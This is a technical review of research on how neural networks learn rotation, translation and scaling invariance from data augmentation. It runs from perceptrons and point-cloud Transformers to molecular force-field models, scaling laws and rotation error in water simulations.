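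*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes fully connected networks trained with quarter turns on images of either digits or clothing and tested on both. The learned invariance carried over better in one direction than in the other. The suggested explanation is that clothing images are more varied, and that networks may interpolate a learned invariance between training images but not extrapolate it as well beyond them. If so, going from digits to clothing, as Moskalev and colleagues did, is the harder direction.

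*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* compared augmented convolutional networks with untrained ones and with networks that have rotation symmetry built in. On unfamiliar images, the augmented networks were slightly less invariant than those with built-in symmetry, but this gap was small compared with the gap between augmented and untrained networks. *Domain Generalization In Robust Invariant Representation* (Gupta, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) likewise reports that representations learned without labels stayed invariant on data from new domains.

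### Whether a large logit error is a defect

A logit error of 98.6 is arguably harmless, because the task is to name the digit, and the augmented perceptron does this almost as well as the weight-tied one. Cross-entropy loss falls as the gap between the correct logit and the others grows, but at a gap of 20 it is already about 0.00000002, and raising the gap to 30 reduces it by almost nothing. Training therefore puts little pressure on the logits to agree between orientations, and the network can solve the task with separate features for each orientation.

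The large gap between the leading logit and the rest keeps changes in the logits from affecting the prediction, but this gap may not exist for unfamiliar images. Suppose a rotation lowers the leading logit by 10 and leaves the rest at 0. If the leading logit starts at 30, the prediction stays the same. If it starts at only 5, as it might for an unfamiliar image, the prediction changes. The rapid failure in the drift experiment could come from shrinking gaps instead of growing changes in the logits. Plotting both the logit error and the distribution error against β would distinguish the two explanations.

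The logit error is a defect only when the inputs no longer resemble the training data, or when someone relies on the logits or saliency maps themselves rather than just the predicted class. The size of the error alone is a poor warning because it depends on the scale of the logits. Comparing the change in the logits with the gap between the two highest logits would better show how close the predicted class is to changing.

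### Spectral decay

The invariance penalty reduced accuracy by 6.1 percentage points for quarter turns and 3.1 for shifts, compared with augmentation alone. Moskalev and colleagues attribute the drop to "spectral decay", in which the penalty makes the network less sensitive to all changes in its input, not only to the chosen transformation. Perfect invariance is not the cause, since the weight-tied networks had it and were the most accurate.

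Their proof concerns a linear map Wx, a single image x and a single transformation G. Let ε = x − Gx be the difference between the image and its transformed copy. The logit error is then ½‖Wε‖², and its gradient with respect to W is Wεεᵀ. Under gradient descent with very small steps,

dW/dt = −Wεεᵀ, so W(t) = W(0) exp(−εεᵀt).

The exponential shrinks the response to ε towards zero and leaves the response to every perpendicular direction unchanged. So the largest singular value of W, which is the strongest response to any input of length 1, cannot grow.

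A small example shows how little this proof establishes. Let W be the row (3, 1), let x be (1, 0), and let G be the quarter turn that takes x to (0, 1). The outputs for x and Gx are 3 and 1, and ε is (1, −1). Minimizing the penalty changes W to (2, 2), which makes both outputs 2. The largest singular value falls from 3.16 to 2.83, but the response to a unit step in the direction (1, 1) is 2.83 before and after. If W had started at (2, 2), the penalty would not have changed it. The proof also leaves out the classification loss, which can increase the weights while the penalty reduces them.

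A linear map must lose much of its sensitivity to be exactly invariant under the whole group. Quarter turns divide the 36×36 pixels of the images in these experiments into 324 sets of four. An invariant linear map must give the four pixels in each set equal weights, so it responds to only 324 of the 1,296 independent directions. The loss is the same if the invariance is built in. A nonlinear network can keep more information by detecting features in each orientation before pooling them, as the weight-tied perceptron does.

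The evidence for a general loss of sensitivity is therefore experimental. Moskalev and colleagues measured the largest singular value of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels. For both quarter turns and shifts, it was considerably smaller in penalized networks than in networks trained with augmentation alone. The same was true with two other penalties, one on the change in the predicted distribution and one on the logit error divided by the squared size of the logits. A network cannot reduce the second of these penalties by shrinking all its logits, so such shrinking does not fully explain the result.

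A smaller maximum singular value limits the response in every direction more tightly, but some responses can still grow. For example, singular values of 10 and 2 could both become 3. The experiment also doesn't show that lower sensitivity caused the drop in accuracy. Training networks with augmentation alone while limiting their sensitivity to the same level would test that. The drop may also be larger than necessary, because Moskalev and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty to align the saliency maps, not to preserve accuracy.

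### Deep linear networks

Duan and Montúfar show that data augmentation can produce true invariance in deep linear networks. Training such a network with squared error on every transformed copy of the data leaves only invariant critical points. They also prove that these are exactly the critical points of a network with the invariance built in, so the two methods have the same global optimum. If training instead penalizes departures from invariance, the optimum approaches this solution as the penalty grows, but it is generally not invariant for a finite penalty.

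The reason is easiest to see for one example with label y. Let W be the network's overall matrix, and let m be the average output over the transformed copies of x. The mean squared error over the copies splits into two parts:

average of ‖W(g·x) − y‖² = ‖m − y‖² + average of ‖W(g·x) − m‖².

Suppose a linear map W gives outputs of 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 for four transformed copies of an input whose label is 1. The mean squared error is 0.05, and all of it comes from the spread of the outputs around their mean m, since m equals the label. Replacing W with its average over the group gives the output m for every copy, which removes the error due to spread and leaves the error due to the difference between m and the label unchanged. The averaged map is still linear and does not need a wider network, so with sufficiently varied data the optimum must be invariant.

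This argument can fail for a nonlinear network, because the average of its outputs over four orientations may be a function that a network of the same size cannot represent. The loss also matters. Squared error is lowest when every copy of a digit gets the same output, while cross-entropy is low for any outputs that score the correct class far enough above the others. That difference could account for much of the 98.6. Duan and Montúfar note that their conclusion generally fails for more complicated networks or other losses.

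In their experiment, a two-layer linear network with five hidden units was trained on 1,000 digits in four orientations. The weights on pixels that map to one another under quarter turns became nearly equal. The non-invariant part of the weights first grew and then shrank, so stopping early would have left the network less invariant. With cross-entropy loss, the non-invariant part also shrank eventually, but this took more passes through the data.

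#### The assumption of varied data

The theorem requires the training images to vary in every direction of the input space. Images of digits may not, because some pixels near the edge may be dark in every image. Training then provides no information about how the weights on those pixels should differ, so the differences between them stay at their random starting values. Clothing fills more of the frame, so these differences can affect the network's output. Even a linear network trained on digits could therefore be invariant on digits but not on clothing.

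Duan and Montúfar also tested their nonlinear networks with 7 or 15 hidden units on random noise. The relative deviation of the outputs over each orbit was not significantly larger than on test digits, and it was smaller after training on 5,000 digits than after training on 1,000. They call the learned invariance "fairly robust".

Random noise makes every pixel nonzero, so this result suggests that the untrained weights did little harm there. But it does not refute the drift experiment, because Duan and Montúfar used two layers instead of five, squared error instead of cross-entropy, and noise instead of clothing. They also reported the median deviation, which is unaffected by very large errors on a minority of inputs. A few such errors can dominate the average divergence that Moskalev and colleagues used.

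### Ensembles of wide networks

A deep ensemble averages the outputs of several networks trained from different random weights. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, prove that this average can be equivariant on every input, including inputs unlike the training data, even if no individual network is.

Like Duan and Montúfar's result for very wide two-layer networks, their proof uses the neural tangent kernel, Θ(x, x′). After training for a time t at learning rate η, the average prediction is

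f(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (I − exp(−ηΘt)) Y.

Here X and Y are the training inputs and labels, Θ(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and the training inputs, and Θ alone is the matrix of kernel values between pairs of training inputs. A perceptron's kernel does not change when both inputs are rotated together, so rotating x has the same effect on the row as rotating all the training images the other way. If the training set contains every rotated copy, this only reorders the images. The matrices in the middle stay the same when their rows and columns are reordered in this way, and all copies of an image have the same label, so f(x) does not change. This holds for every t, so the average is invariant throughout training.

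A similar argument works for networks of finite width. Rotating the first-layer weights of a perceptron gives a new network that responds to a rotated image exactly as the old one responds to the original. With the usual Gaussian starting values, both sets of weights are equally likely, and training on all rotated copies of the images preserves the relation between them. If one network outputs 3 for an upright image and 1 after a half turn, its counterpart outputs 1 and 3, so their average is 2 in both cases. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) proves the result for finite networks trained with random augmentation, provided that the starting weights and the architecture are compatible with the group.

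Both proofs concern the average over all possible starting weights, while the perceptrons in the drift experiment were single networks. Gerken and Kessel's theorem also assumes infinite width, squared error, a finite group and a training set that contains every transformed copy of each example. A practical ensemble has finitely many members of finite width, and its error from random starting weights shrinks only with the square root of the number of members. For continuous rotations, Gerken and Kessel bound the error in terms of the largest angle between any rotation and the nearest one in the training set.

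Their experiments show that an ensemble can be much closer to invariant than its members. They trained perceptrons to predict the energy of a 5×5 grid of magnetic spins, a quantity that stays the same when the grid is rotated by a quarter turn. On inputs far outside the training range, the predictions of single networks varied across rotations of the same grid by 82% of a typical energy. For large ensembles of wide networks, the variation was about 0.8%. The result for single networks is consistent with Moskalev and colleagues' finding that augmentation does not guarantee invariance away from the training data.

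They also trained convolutional networks on rotated images of clothing and tested them on images of digits. The table gives the average number of orientations of a digit, including the original, for which a network made the same prediction as it did for the original. The methods used roughly the same number of parameters.

| Method | 4 rotations | 8 rotations | 16 rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation only | 3.41 | 6.73 | 12.77 |
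| Augmented ensemble of 100 | 3.85 | 7.72 | 15.24 |
| Built-in rotation symmetry (E2CNN) | 4.00 | 7.71 | 15.08 |

Excluding the original orientation, which always agrees with itself, augmentation alone preserved the prediction for about 80% of quarter and half turns, and the ensemble for 95%. The built-in symmetry was exact for 4 rotations but not for 8 or 16, because turning a pixel grid by angles that aren't multiples of 90° requires interpolation. Augmentation alone failed much less here than the drift experiment suggests, but this experiment goes from clothing to digits, probably the easier direction, and counts only changes in the predicted class.

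In a further test on tissue images, Gerken and Kessel found that an ensemble of five networks was more invariant than its members, and that an ensemble of 20 increased the difference. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) extends the theory to networks that learn a probability distribution over their weights. It derives conditions for exact equivariance and bounds on the error when those conditions fail.

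#### Averaging one network over the orbit

For a small known group, averaging a single trained network's outputs over every transformed copy of the input gives exact invariance, even on unfamiliar inputs. Transforming the input only reorders the copies, so the average stays the same. Quarter turns require four passes through one network, compared with 100 trained networks for the ensemble in the table.

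*Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) compared data augmentation with built-in symmetry in two-layer networks. Networks augmented only during training reached the target performance only on the smallest problems, while networks with built-in symmetry also reached it on larger ones. The augmented networks matched them once their outputs were averaged at test time over all transformed copies of each input (its orbit). This averaging guarantees only that the answer is the same in every orientation, not that it is correct. For example, a digit classifier shown a picture of a shoe would give the same wrong answer at all four angles.

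## Which symmetries a small Transformer learns from augmented point clouds

The perceptrons in the drift experiment lost their invariance as the images changed from digits to clothing. Inputs can also fall outside the training range while the objects stay the same, for instance if a network trained on rotations of up to 90° is given one of 150°. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Engelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small Transformer on point clouds, here sets of points on the surface of an object. They also compared how easily the network learned different symmetries, and looked inside it for the computations that make its output invariant.

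### The network and its training data

The Transformer represents each point as a token, which is a list of numbers. Its main operation, self-attention, computes a score for every pair of tokens and converts each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It then multiplies every token by a learned matrix and averages the results using these weights. A residual connection adds the average to the original token, and a small perceptron processes the sum.

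The network had two such blocks, each with a single attention head (one set of scores). Each token had 64 numbers, and the network had about 51,000 parameters. It added up the final tokens before classifying the cloud, so the order of the points made no difference.

One dataset was ModelNet10, which contains computer models of furniture and similar objects in ten classes. Santos-Escriche and colleagues took 1,024 points from each object, with coordinates between −1 and 1. Stretching can make these labels unreliable, because a stretched night stand can look like a dresser. They therefore made a second dataset, 3D Topology, with five classes: a sphere, a torus, a double torus, two separate spheres and two linked tori. Stretching or shearing these shapes doesn't change the number of holes or pieces, or whether the tori are linked, so the labels remain correct.

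In most of the analyses, each training example had 16 or 32 transformed copies. The topology dataset has 100 training clouds per class, and adding 16 copies of each brought the total to 8,500. To choose each transformation, Santos-Escriche and colleagues drew a random coefficient for each generator of the group, summed the generators weighted by these coefficients, and exponentiated the sum.

The invariance error measures how much the predicted probabilities change. It is the same distribution error used in the perceptron experiments. Three other measures, including the logit error, led to the same conclusions. The measures agreed most for scaling and least for translation.

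### Which symmetries were easiest

The results fell into three levels. Santos-Escriche and colleagues plot accuracy and invariance error as curves without giving exact values, so the order of the levels is clearer than the size of the gaps between them. The table also lists the number of free parameters in each group.

| Learnability | Group | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | Uniform scaling | 1 |
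| Easiest | Translation | 3 |
| Easiest | Rotation, with or without reflection | 3 |
| Harder | Rotation and translation | 6 |
| Harder | Rotation, translation and scaling | 7 |
| Hardest | Linear maps that preserve volume | 8 |
| Hardest | All invertible linear maps | 9 |
| Hardest | Affine maps (linear maps with translation) | 12 |

Santos-Escriche and colleagues mainly distinguish groups that preserve angles from the linear and affine groups, which do not. But the number of parameters rises in the same order, which could explain much of the result. Testing every combination of two values per parameter takes 2 copies for scaling, 8 for rotation, 128 for the seven-parameter group and 4,096 for affine maps, so sixteen copies sample the larger groups very sparsely. A shear along one axis would separate the two explanations, because it changes angles but has only one parameter. If the network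 learned it as easily as scaling, preserving angles would matter less than the ordering suggests.

They do use sparse coverage to explain why combinations are harder than their parts. If f is exactly invariant to rotations R and translations t, it is invariant to their combination, because f(t(Rx)) = f(Rx) = f(x). But if a network is only roughly invariant to each, the errors can add up. Copies from a combined group also rarely contain a pure rotation or a pure shift, so the network gets little direct training on either. The parts may also place conflicting requirements on the same attention layer.

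The ordering also appeared on 3D Tetris, a set of eight shapes with four points each, but this is weaker evidence because shears change the angles that distinguish the shapes, and two of the shapes are mirror images of each other. A network that is exactly invariant to reflections can therefore classify at most 87.5% of a balanced test set correctly.

### Transformations larger than those in training

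For the easiest groups, Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained on small transformations and tested on larger ones. The last two columns of the table show the largest coordinate a point can reach if its coordinates start between −1 and 1, as they do in ModelNet10.

| Transformation | Training range | Test range | Largest coordinate in training | Largest coordinate in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0–90° | 90–180° | 1.7 | 1.7 |
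| Scaling | ×1–1.5 | ×1.5–2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Translation | 0–1.5 | 1.5–3 | 2.5 | 4 |

The invariance extended to rotations and scalings larger than those in training. It was weaker for translation, although translation had been among the easiest symmetries within the training range. On QM9, a dataset of small molecules, the Transformer also kept most of its accuracy and invariance in the test range, but was again weaker on translation. Training on more augmented copies within the training range also improved the results outside it.

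One possible reason is that a large rotation requires less extrapolation than a large shift. A rotated object stays in the region of space that the training clouds covered, while a shift of 3 moves most of its points outside that region.

The rotation test may also be milder than its range suggests. If the range applies to the coefficient of each of the three rotation generators, the largest transformation has a total angle of 180° × √3, or about 312°, which is equivalent to a 48° turn in the opposite direction. Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, found a similar problem in their benchmark of ten point-cloud architectures. When they rotated objects about three axes at once, the true angle was greatest at a nominal angle of about 90°, so they excluded these rotations from their statistics.

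#### DeepSets and PointNet

Santos-Escriche and colleagues ran the same test on two older architectures. DeepSets processes each point separately and adds up the results. PointNet also processes points separately, but it first multiplies their coordinates by a 3×3 matrix that a smaller network predicts from the whole cloud. Such a matrix can undo a rotation or a change of size, but not a shift.

Neither architecture has attention, so the comparison is relevant to whether the Transformer's structure is inherently suited to these symmetries, as Santos-Escriche and colleagues suggest. However, they matched the networks by parameter count, which left PointNet with only nine features per point in its early layers. About two thirds of its 51,000 parameters were in the networks that predict matrices. A comparison at this size provides little evidence about how a full-sized PointNet would extrapolate.

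#### Other tests of extrapolation

Learned rotation invariance does not always extend to orientations outside the training range. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, Wang (2026) trained networks to predict the next state of a scene, using only orientations between 0° and 90° about one axis. For 3D point clouds, the error of a network without built-in symmetry was about 17 times as large in the worst unseen range of orientations as in the training range. The experiment was small and used a different task, but it is a reason not to generalize from one successful classifier.

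A network trained on the full range of rotations doesn't have to extrapolate. Chowdhury and colleagues found that standard architectures trained this way lost some accuracy under rotation, but about the same amount at every angle. The three architectures they tested with built-in rotation invariance were the most robust to rotation but ranked among the least robust to noise on four of five datasets.

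### Rotation and inner products

The attention score for two points is proportional to xᵢBxⱼᵀ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the points' coordinates as row vectors and B is the product of two learned matrices. If B is the identity, the score is proportional to the inner product of the two points, which depends only on their distances from the origin and the angle between them.

For the points (2, 0) and (1, 1), the first point's score is 4 with itself and 2 with the second point, which gives attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. A quarter turn moves the points to (0, 2) and (−1, 1). The scores are still 4 and 2, so the weights don't change. If B instead doubles the vertical coordinate's contribution to the score, the turn changes the scores from 4 and 2 to 8 and 4, and the weights become 0.98 and 0.02.

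Like the probabilities computed from logits, the attention weights depend only on the differences between a point's scores. Santos-Escriche and colleagues prove that a rotation R leaves the weights unchanged exactly when

xᵢ(RBRᵀ − B)(xⱼ − xₖ)ᵀ = 0

for every three points in the cloud. A multiple of the identity satisfies this for all clouds and all rotations. Other matrices may satisfy it, or nearly do so, only for the clouds in a particular dataset.

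In the trained Transformers, the attention weights of both blocks changed little under rotation, and more training copies made them more stable. This observation was not tested with an ablation. It is also only part of an explanation, because stable weights alone do not make the output invariant. In the example with B equal to the identity, the weighted average of the two points is (1.88, 0.12) before the quarter turn and (−0.12, 1.88) after it. The average turns with the cloud, so a later part of the network has to discard its direction.

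The inner products are preserved because the tokens contain coordinates. This may be why image networks did worse on a related test. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) trained a perceptron, a convolutional network and a vision transformer on digits at eight angles, but left out the upright pose of one digit. All three networks were much less accurate on the missing pose than on other test images, even after more than 1,000 passes through the data. They improved when the training set contained more angles, which brought the nearest training poses closer to the missing one. Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that isn't built into their architecture. In a vision transformer, a 45° turn redistributes the brightness among the patches, which changes the inner products between them, so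 the mechanism for point clouds is unavailable.

### Translation and relative coordinates

Shifting a point cloud changes its coordinates but not the differences between its points. If the cloud consists of (1, 2) and (4, 6), subtracting the first point from both gives (0, 0) and (3, 4). After a shift of 10 along both axes, the points are (11, 12) and (14, 16), and subtracting the first point from both still gives (0, 0) and (3, 4).

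A Transformer can do this subtraction with attention and the residual connection. Attention selects a landmark point and returns its coordinates with the sign reversed, and the residual connection adds them to each point. Any weighted average of the points can replace the landmark, as long as the weights sum to 1 and do not change under the shift. The average then moves by the same amount as the points, so the shift cancels.

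In the first block of the Transformers trained with shifts, attention put nearly all its weight on one point, often the same one in every shifted copy of a cloud. This rules out two alternatives that Santos-Escriche and colleagues considered, which were subtracting the mean, which requires equal weights, and comparing each point with its neighbours. The attention output also pointed in the opposite direction to the residual, as subtraction requires, but this is weak evidence because it would do so even if it cancelled only half of a large shift.

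An ablation gives stronger support. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained networks with two attention layers and no perceptrons, with and without residual connections. Only the network with residual connections both solved the topology task and became invariant to translation. The same happened on 3D Tetris.

Landmarks also show how symmetries can conflict, because a simple rule for choosing a landmark can work for translation but fail for rotation. For example, the point farthest to the right is the same after a shift, but a different point is farthest to the right after a half turn.

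### Scaling and normalization

Before attention, each block applies layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. This removes any common factor, so the tokens (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22).

Two parts of the network interfere with this. When it converts coordinates into tokens, the network adds a constant called a bias, which does not grow with the object. With a bias of (1, 0, 0), the tokens in the example are (2, 2, 3) and (3, 4, 6), which remain different after normalization. The residual connection also bypasses the normalization. If the residual is 1 and the attention output is 10, doubling the object's size raises the residual to 2 and their sum from 11 to 12, or by 9%. If the attention output were 1, the sum would rise by 50%.

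The trained Transformer reduced the second problem by making the attention output larger than the residual, but only in its second block. Its attention weights were also mostly stable under scaling. In an ablation, a network of two normalized attention layers without residual connections or perceptrons easily became invariant to scale and solved the topology task, so normalized attention is enough for both in a simple network.

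### Outputs that should move with the cloud

To test equivariance to rotation, Santos-Escriche and colleagues also trained the Transformer to predict the direction perpendicular to the surface at each point. For translation and scaling, they trained it to predict, for each point, the centre of the part containing that point, such as the wing of an aeroplane. With 16 copies per object, the equivariance error was mostly low both inside and outside the training range.

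If the attention weights are invariant and the values they average rotate with the input, the average rotates too. The values rotate correctly on every input only if the value matrix is a multiple of the identity, and the learned matrix was not. But on the test objects, the inner products between values hardly changed under rotation, which is consistent with approximate equivariance on those objects. The symmetry therefore depended on properties of the data and was not guaranteed by the weights. If the data change, it could fail in the way seen in the drift experiment.

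### Heads, positional encodings and size

Networks with two or four attention heads behaved much like those with one. They did slightly better on combined groups, possibly because they had more parameters. In a network trained on rotations and translations together, one head was more invariant than the other to both, so the heads had not each specialized in one symmetry. Invariance to translations beyond the training range varied with the number of heads, but without a clear trend.

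Four ways of giving the network extra information about positions also made little difference to accuracy or invariance. Two of them supply relative displacements directly, so one might have expected them to help with translation. These experiments used only the four-point Tetris shapes, where finding a landmark is easy.

All the full Transformers that Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained had two blocks and 64 numbers per token, so their study provides no evidence about how depth or width affects a learned symmetry. In larger models of molecules, Shen, Nowara and Maser (2025) found that rotation error fell quickly regardless of model size (*Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*).

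### What the mechanism adds to a low error

A low invariance error describes only the clouds and transformations tested, but knowing the mechanism also lets us predict what should happen with others. If the attention scores are inner products of coordinates, a rotation of 170° leaves them unchanged, just as one of 10° does. This gives us a reason to trust the attention weights at untested angles.

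Knowing the mechanism can also help predict failures that the error doesn't reveal. If attention measures every position from a landmark, one stray point from a faulty sensor could become the landmark and change all the relative coordinates. For scaling, the residual grows with the object while the normalized attention output does not, so an imbalance between them that protects the network at twice the original size may not protect it at twenty times. The network could also fail on very small objects because the bias would dominate their tokens. The tests covered only enlargements up to a factor of two.

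This extra trust depends on whether the full network uses the proposed mechanism. The ablations for translation and scaling show what simpler networks can learn, but Santos-Escriche and colleagues leave direct interventions on trained Transformers to future work. One could run a trained network on a rotated cloud but give it the attention weights from the original cloud. If changes in those weights cause the remaining invariance error, the error should fall. For translation, one could force attention onto a different landmark in each shifted copy, which should make the error rise sharply.

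## Model size and rotation error in molecular models

A molecule is also a point cloud, with a chemical element attached to each point. Its potential energy does not change when the whole molecule rotates, and the force on each atom rotates with the molecule. These symmetries are exact, so any change in a network's predicted energy under rotation is an error. Energies and forces have physical units, so we can compare the rotation error with the network's total error or with the energy of thermal motion.

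Interatomic potentials are models that predict energies and forces from the positions of atoms, replacing much slower quantum-mechanical calculations. In a simulation, the predicted forces determine how the atoms move over a very short time step, and the model then computes forces for the new positions.

### Energy, forces and torque

Some potentials compute the forces by differentiating the predicted energy E with respect to the atoms' positions. The force on atom i is fᵢ = −∂E/∂xᵢ, and if E is exactly invariant, these forces are exactly equivariant. Other potentials predict the forces as separate outputs, which saves computation, but the network has to learn how forces rotate.

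The Lie derivative of the energy has a physical meaning here. Under a rotation about an axis n, atom i starts to move in the direction n × xᵢ, so the energy changes at the rate

Σᵢ (∂E/∂xᵢ)·(n × xᵢ) = −n · Σᵢ (xᵢ × fᵢ).

The sum on the right is the total torque, the turning effect of the forces on the molecule. It should be zero for an isolated molecule. If the network's energy depends slightly on orientation, the simulated molecule has a torque that a real one would not.

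### Why some models leave the symmetry to training

AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, had equivariance built into its architecture. Santos-Escriche and colleagues cite its successor, AlphaFold 3, as a notable example of a model that relies on data augmentation instead. They also mention Orb-v3, an interatomic potential whose training loss includes an extra term to encourage equivariance without guaranteeing it.

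Exactly equivariant networks are harder to implement and scale, and they can represent only functions that have the symmetry. For an isolated molecule, this restriction should exclude only incorrect functions, although a particular equivariant architecture may also exclude some correct ones.

Schlesinger and colleagues cite AlphaFold 3 and similar models as evidence that unconstrained networks can outperform equivariant ones given the same amount of compute. But AlphaFold 3 differs from AlphaFold 2 in many ways besides symmetry. A fairer test is to train both kinds of network on the same task at a range of sizes.

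### Accuracy at larger scale

Scaling studies fit the test loss L of many networks to a formula such as

L = A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are fitted constants. The cost of training is proportional to N × D. If one divides a compute budget C between the two in the best way, the loss falls as 1/C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α + β). Two architectures with the same γ keep the same ratio of losses at every budget, while a difference in γ makes the ratio grow or shrink steadily.

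*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared a standard transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer (GATr) on a task with rigid objects that fall and collide. GATr has a similar structure to the standard transformer but guarantees equivariance to rotations, reflections and shifts. The training budgets ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

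Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of interatomic potential on up to 34 million molecular structures, using each structure once. All four are networks that pass messages between neighbouring atoms. One is a plain network with no built-in rotation symmetry. GemNet-OC uses only distances and angles, which rotation does not change. EGNN also carries vectors, and eSEN carries higher-order quantities that describe finer angular detail. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tuned each network at about one million parameters, then widened it until it filled the memory of one 40 GB graphics processor.

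| Task | Network | Rotation symmetry | α (parameters) | β (data) | γ (compute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid bodies | Transformer | Learned | 0.909 | 0.379 | 0.268 |
| Rigid bodies | GATr | Built in | 0.348 | 0.734 | 0.236 |
| Molecules | Plain message passing | Learned | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.142 |
| Molecules | EGNN | Built in | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 |
| Molecules | GemNet-OC | Built in | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.255 |
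| Molecules | eSEN | Built in | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.403 |

On rigid bodies, GATr had about half the transformer's loss at every compute budget. In the fitted curves, the transformer's loss is 2.3 times GATr's at the smallest budget and 1.8 times at the largest, but the confidence intervals for the two compute exponents overlap, so the drop is not clear evidence that the gap narrows. By the same fit, the transformer would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its loss. Slower software could offset much of GATr's advantage, because two networks with the same nominal operation count differed in training time by as much as a factor of ten.

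The gap was wider on molecules, where halving the loss takes about 130 times as much compute for the plain network and 5.6 times as much for eSEN. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the same ranking when they measured hours of training instead of compute.

#### How much of the difference is due to symmetry

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that equivariance matters more at larger scales, but their exponents suggest that richer geometric features account for most of the widening gap between models. Building in the symmetry raises the exponent γ from 0.142 for the plain network to 0.173 for EGNN. The much larger increase, to 0.403, is between EGNN and eSEN, which are both exactly equivariant. The exponent also rose when they increased the order of eSEN's angular features from 2 to 4.

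A theoretical estimate suggests the same. Zhao and Ren (2026) calculate in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that removing rotations and shifts from the description of a molecule with d coordinates should raise an approximation exponent by a fraction 6/(d − 6). The molecules in the scaling study average about 27 atoms, or 81 coordinates, so the predicted increase is 8%. The measured parameter exponent was 39% higher for EGNN than for the plain network and 193% higher for eSEN.

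The plain network may also be a poor representative of unconstrained models. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out ordinary transformers because training them was unstable on this task. At a fixed size of about one million parameters, the plain network became less accurate as it got deeper, while the equivariant networks they tested kept improving up to 12 to 16 layers. The rigid-body study isolates the effect of symmetry better because GATr and the standard transformer are more alike, though it uses a different task.

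Neither result justifies extrapolating far beyond the tested budgets. *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?* (2026) cites work on optical properties of materials where a single power law did not fit the full range of dataset sizes.

#### Augmentation and symmetry penalties

Data augmentation can make up for a shortage of data. Brehmer and colleagues found that, with a fixed compute budget, a transformer trained with augmentation matched GATr on small datasets if it made thousands of passes through them. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained on 1% of their data for 100 passes, and the plain network eventually overfitted without augmentation. Adding augmentation returned its compute exponent to about 0.14, the same as with fresh data, but the gap between it and eSEN still grew.

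They also added a penalty for wrong predictions on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The compute exponent stayed the same, but each training step took six times as much compute. At γ = 0.14, needing six times the compute for the same result is equivalent to a loss almost 30% higher at a fixed budget. The parameter exponent fell. They interpret this as a greater benefit for larger models, but in the formula above, a lower α means that extra parameters reduce the loss more slowly. They also tried a penalty on derivatives along the rotation generators, similar to the one in Orb-v3, but could not get training to run stably.

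### Rotation error in simulations of water

The losses in these studies measure accuracy. An unconstrained network could become more accurate while its remaining error depends on orientation at least as much as before, so rotation error needs a separate measurement.

Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2024), in *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning*, measured rotation error in the Point Edge Transformer (PET). PET is always invariant to shifts and to the order of the atoms, but it has to learn rotational symmetry because it works with the raw components of the vectors between atoms. They trained it on 1,593 configurations of bulk water, giving each one a new random orientation in every pass. The rotation error in the table is the average difference between PET's raw prediction and its mean prediction over 150 rotations and reflections. Energies are in thousandths of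 an electronvolt (meV), and an ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre.

| Structures | Energy error from rotation (meV) | Force error from rotation (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|
| Test set, 64 molecules each | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| Simulated liquid, 512 molecules | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| Single molecule in vacuum | 2.7 | 12.0 |

On the test set, PET's total errors were 74 meV for energy and 17 meV/Å for force, so the rotation errors were about 7% and 12% of these. The force error was ten times as large for the single molecule as for the simulated liquid, which makes sense because PET had trained only on bulk water. But an energy error of 2.7 meV is only about a tenth of the thermal energy at room temperature.

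In vacuum, the false torque made the molecule's angular momentum change direction, although it should stay constant. The molecule also slightly preferred some orientations to others. In the liquid, Langer and colleagues found almost no preferred orientation. The molecules' spacing, relative orientations and rates of diffusion and reorientation matched those in simulations that averaged PET over rotations, within statistical error. The broken symmetry therefore did little harm, but this comparison cannot detect errors that the raw and averaged versions share.

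They also tested nine arrangements of the hydrogen atoms in ice, whose energies differ by only about 0.3 meV per molecule. Rotation error changed these relative energies by about 0.02 meV per molecule, too little to matter in most cases.

### Averaging over rotations at test time

Averaging over a grid of 36 rotations and reflections reduced the error in the forces by at least a factor of ten, in the liquid and in vacuum. Some error remains because turning the molecule by an angle between two grid points produces a different set of 36 copies, which can slightly change the average. Finer grids can make the error arbitrarily small, but they require more computation.

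The part of the energy that depended on orientation was small and changed slowly during a simulation. Langer and colleagues therefore used PET's raw forces at most steps and computed the average only at every tenth, which reduced the number of network evaluations per step from 36 to about five. Another method needs less computation. It applies one random rotation before each evaluation, which removes any preferred direction on average but adds noise to the forces. With a thermostat to absorb the noise, the average kinetic energy corresponded to a temperature within 0.2 K of the 300 K target.

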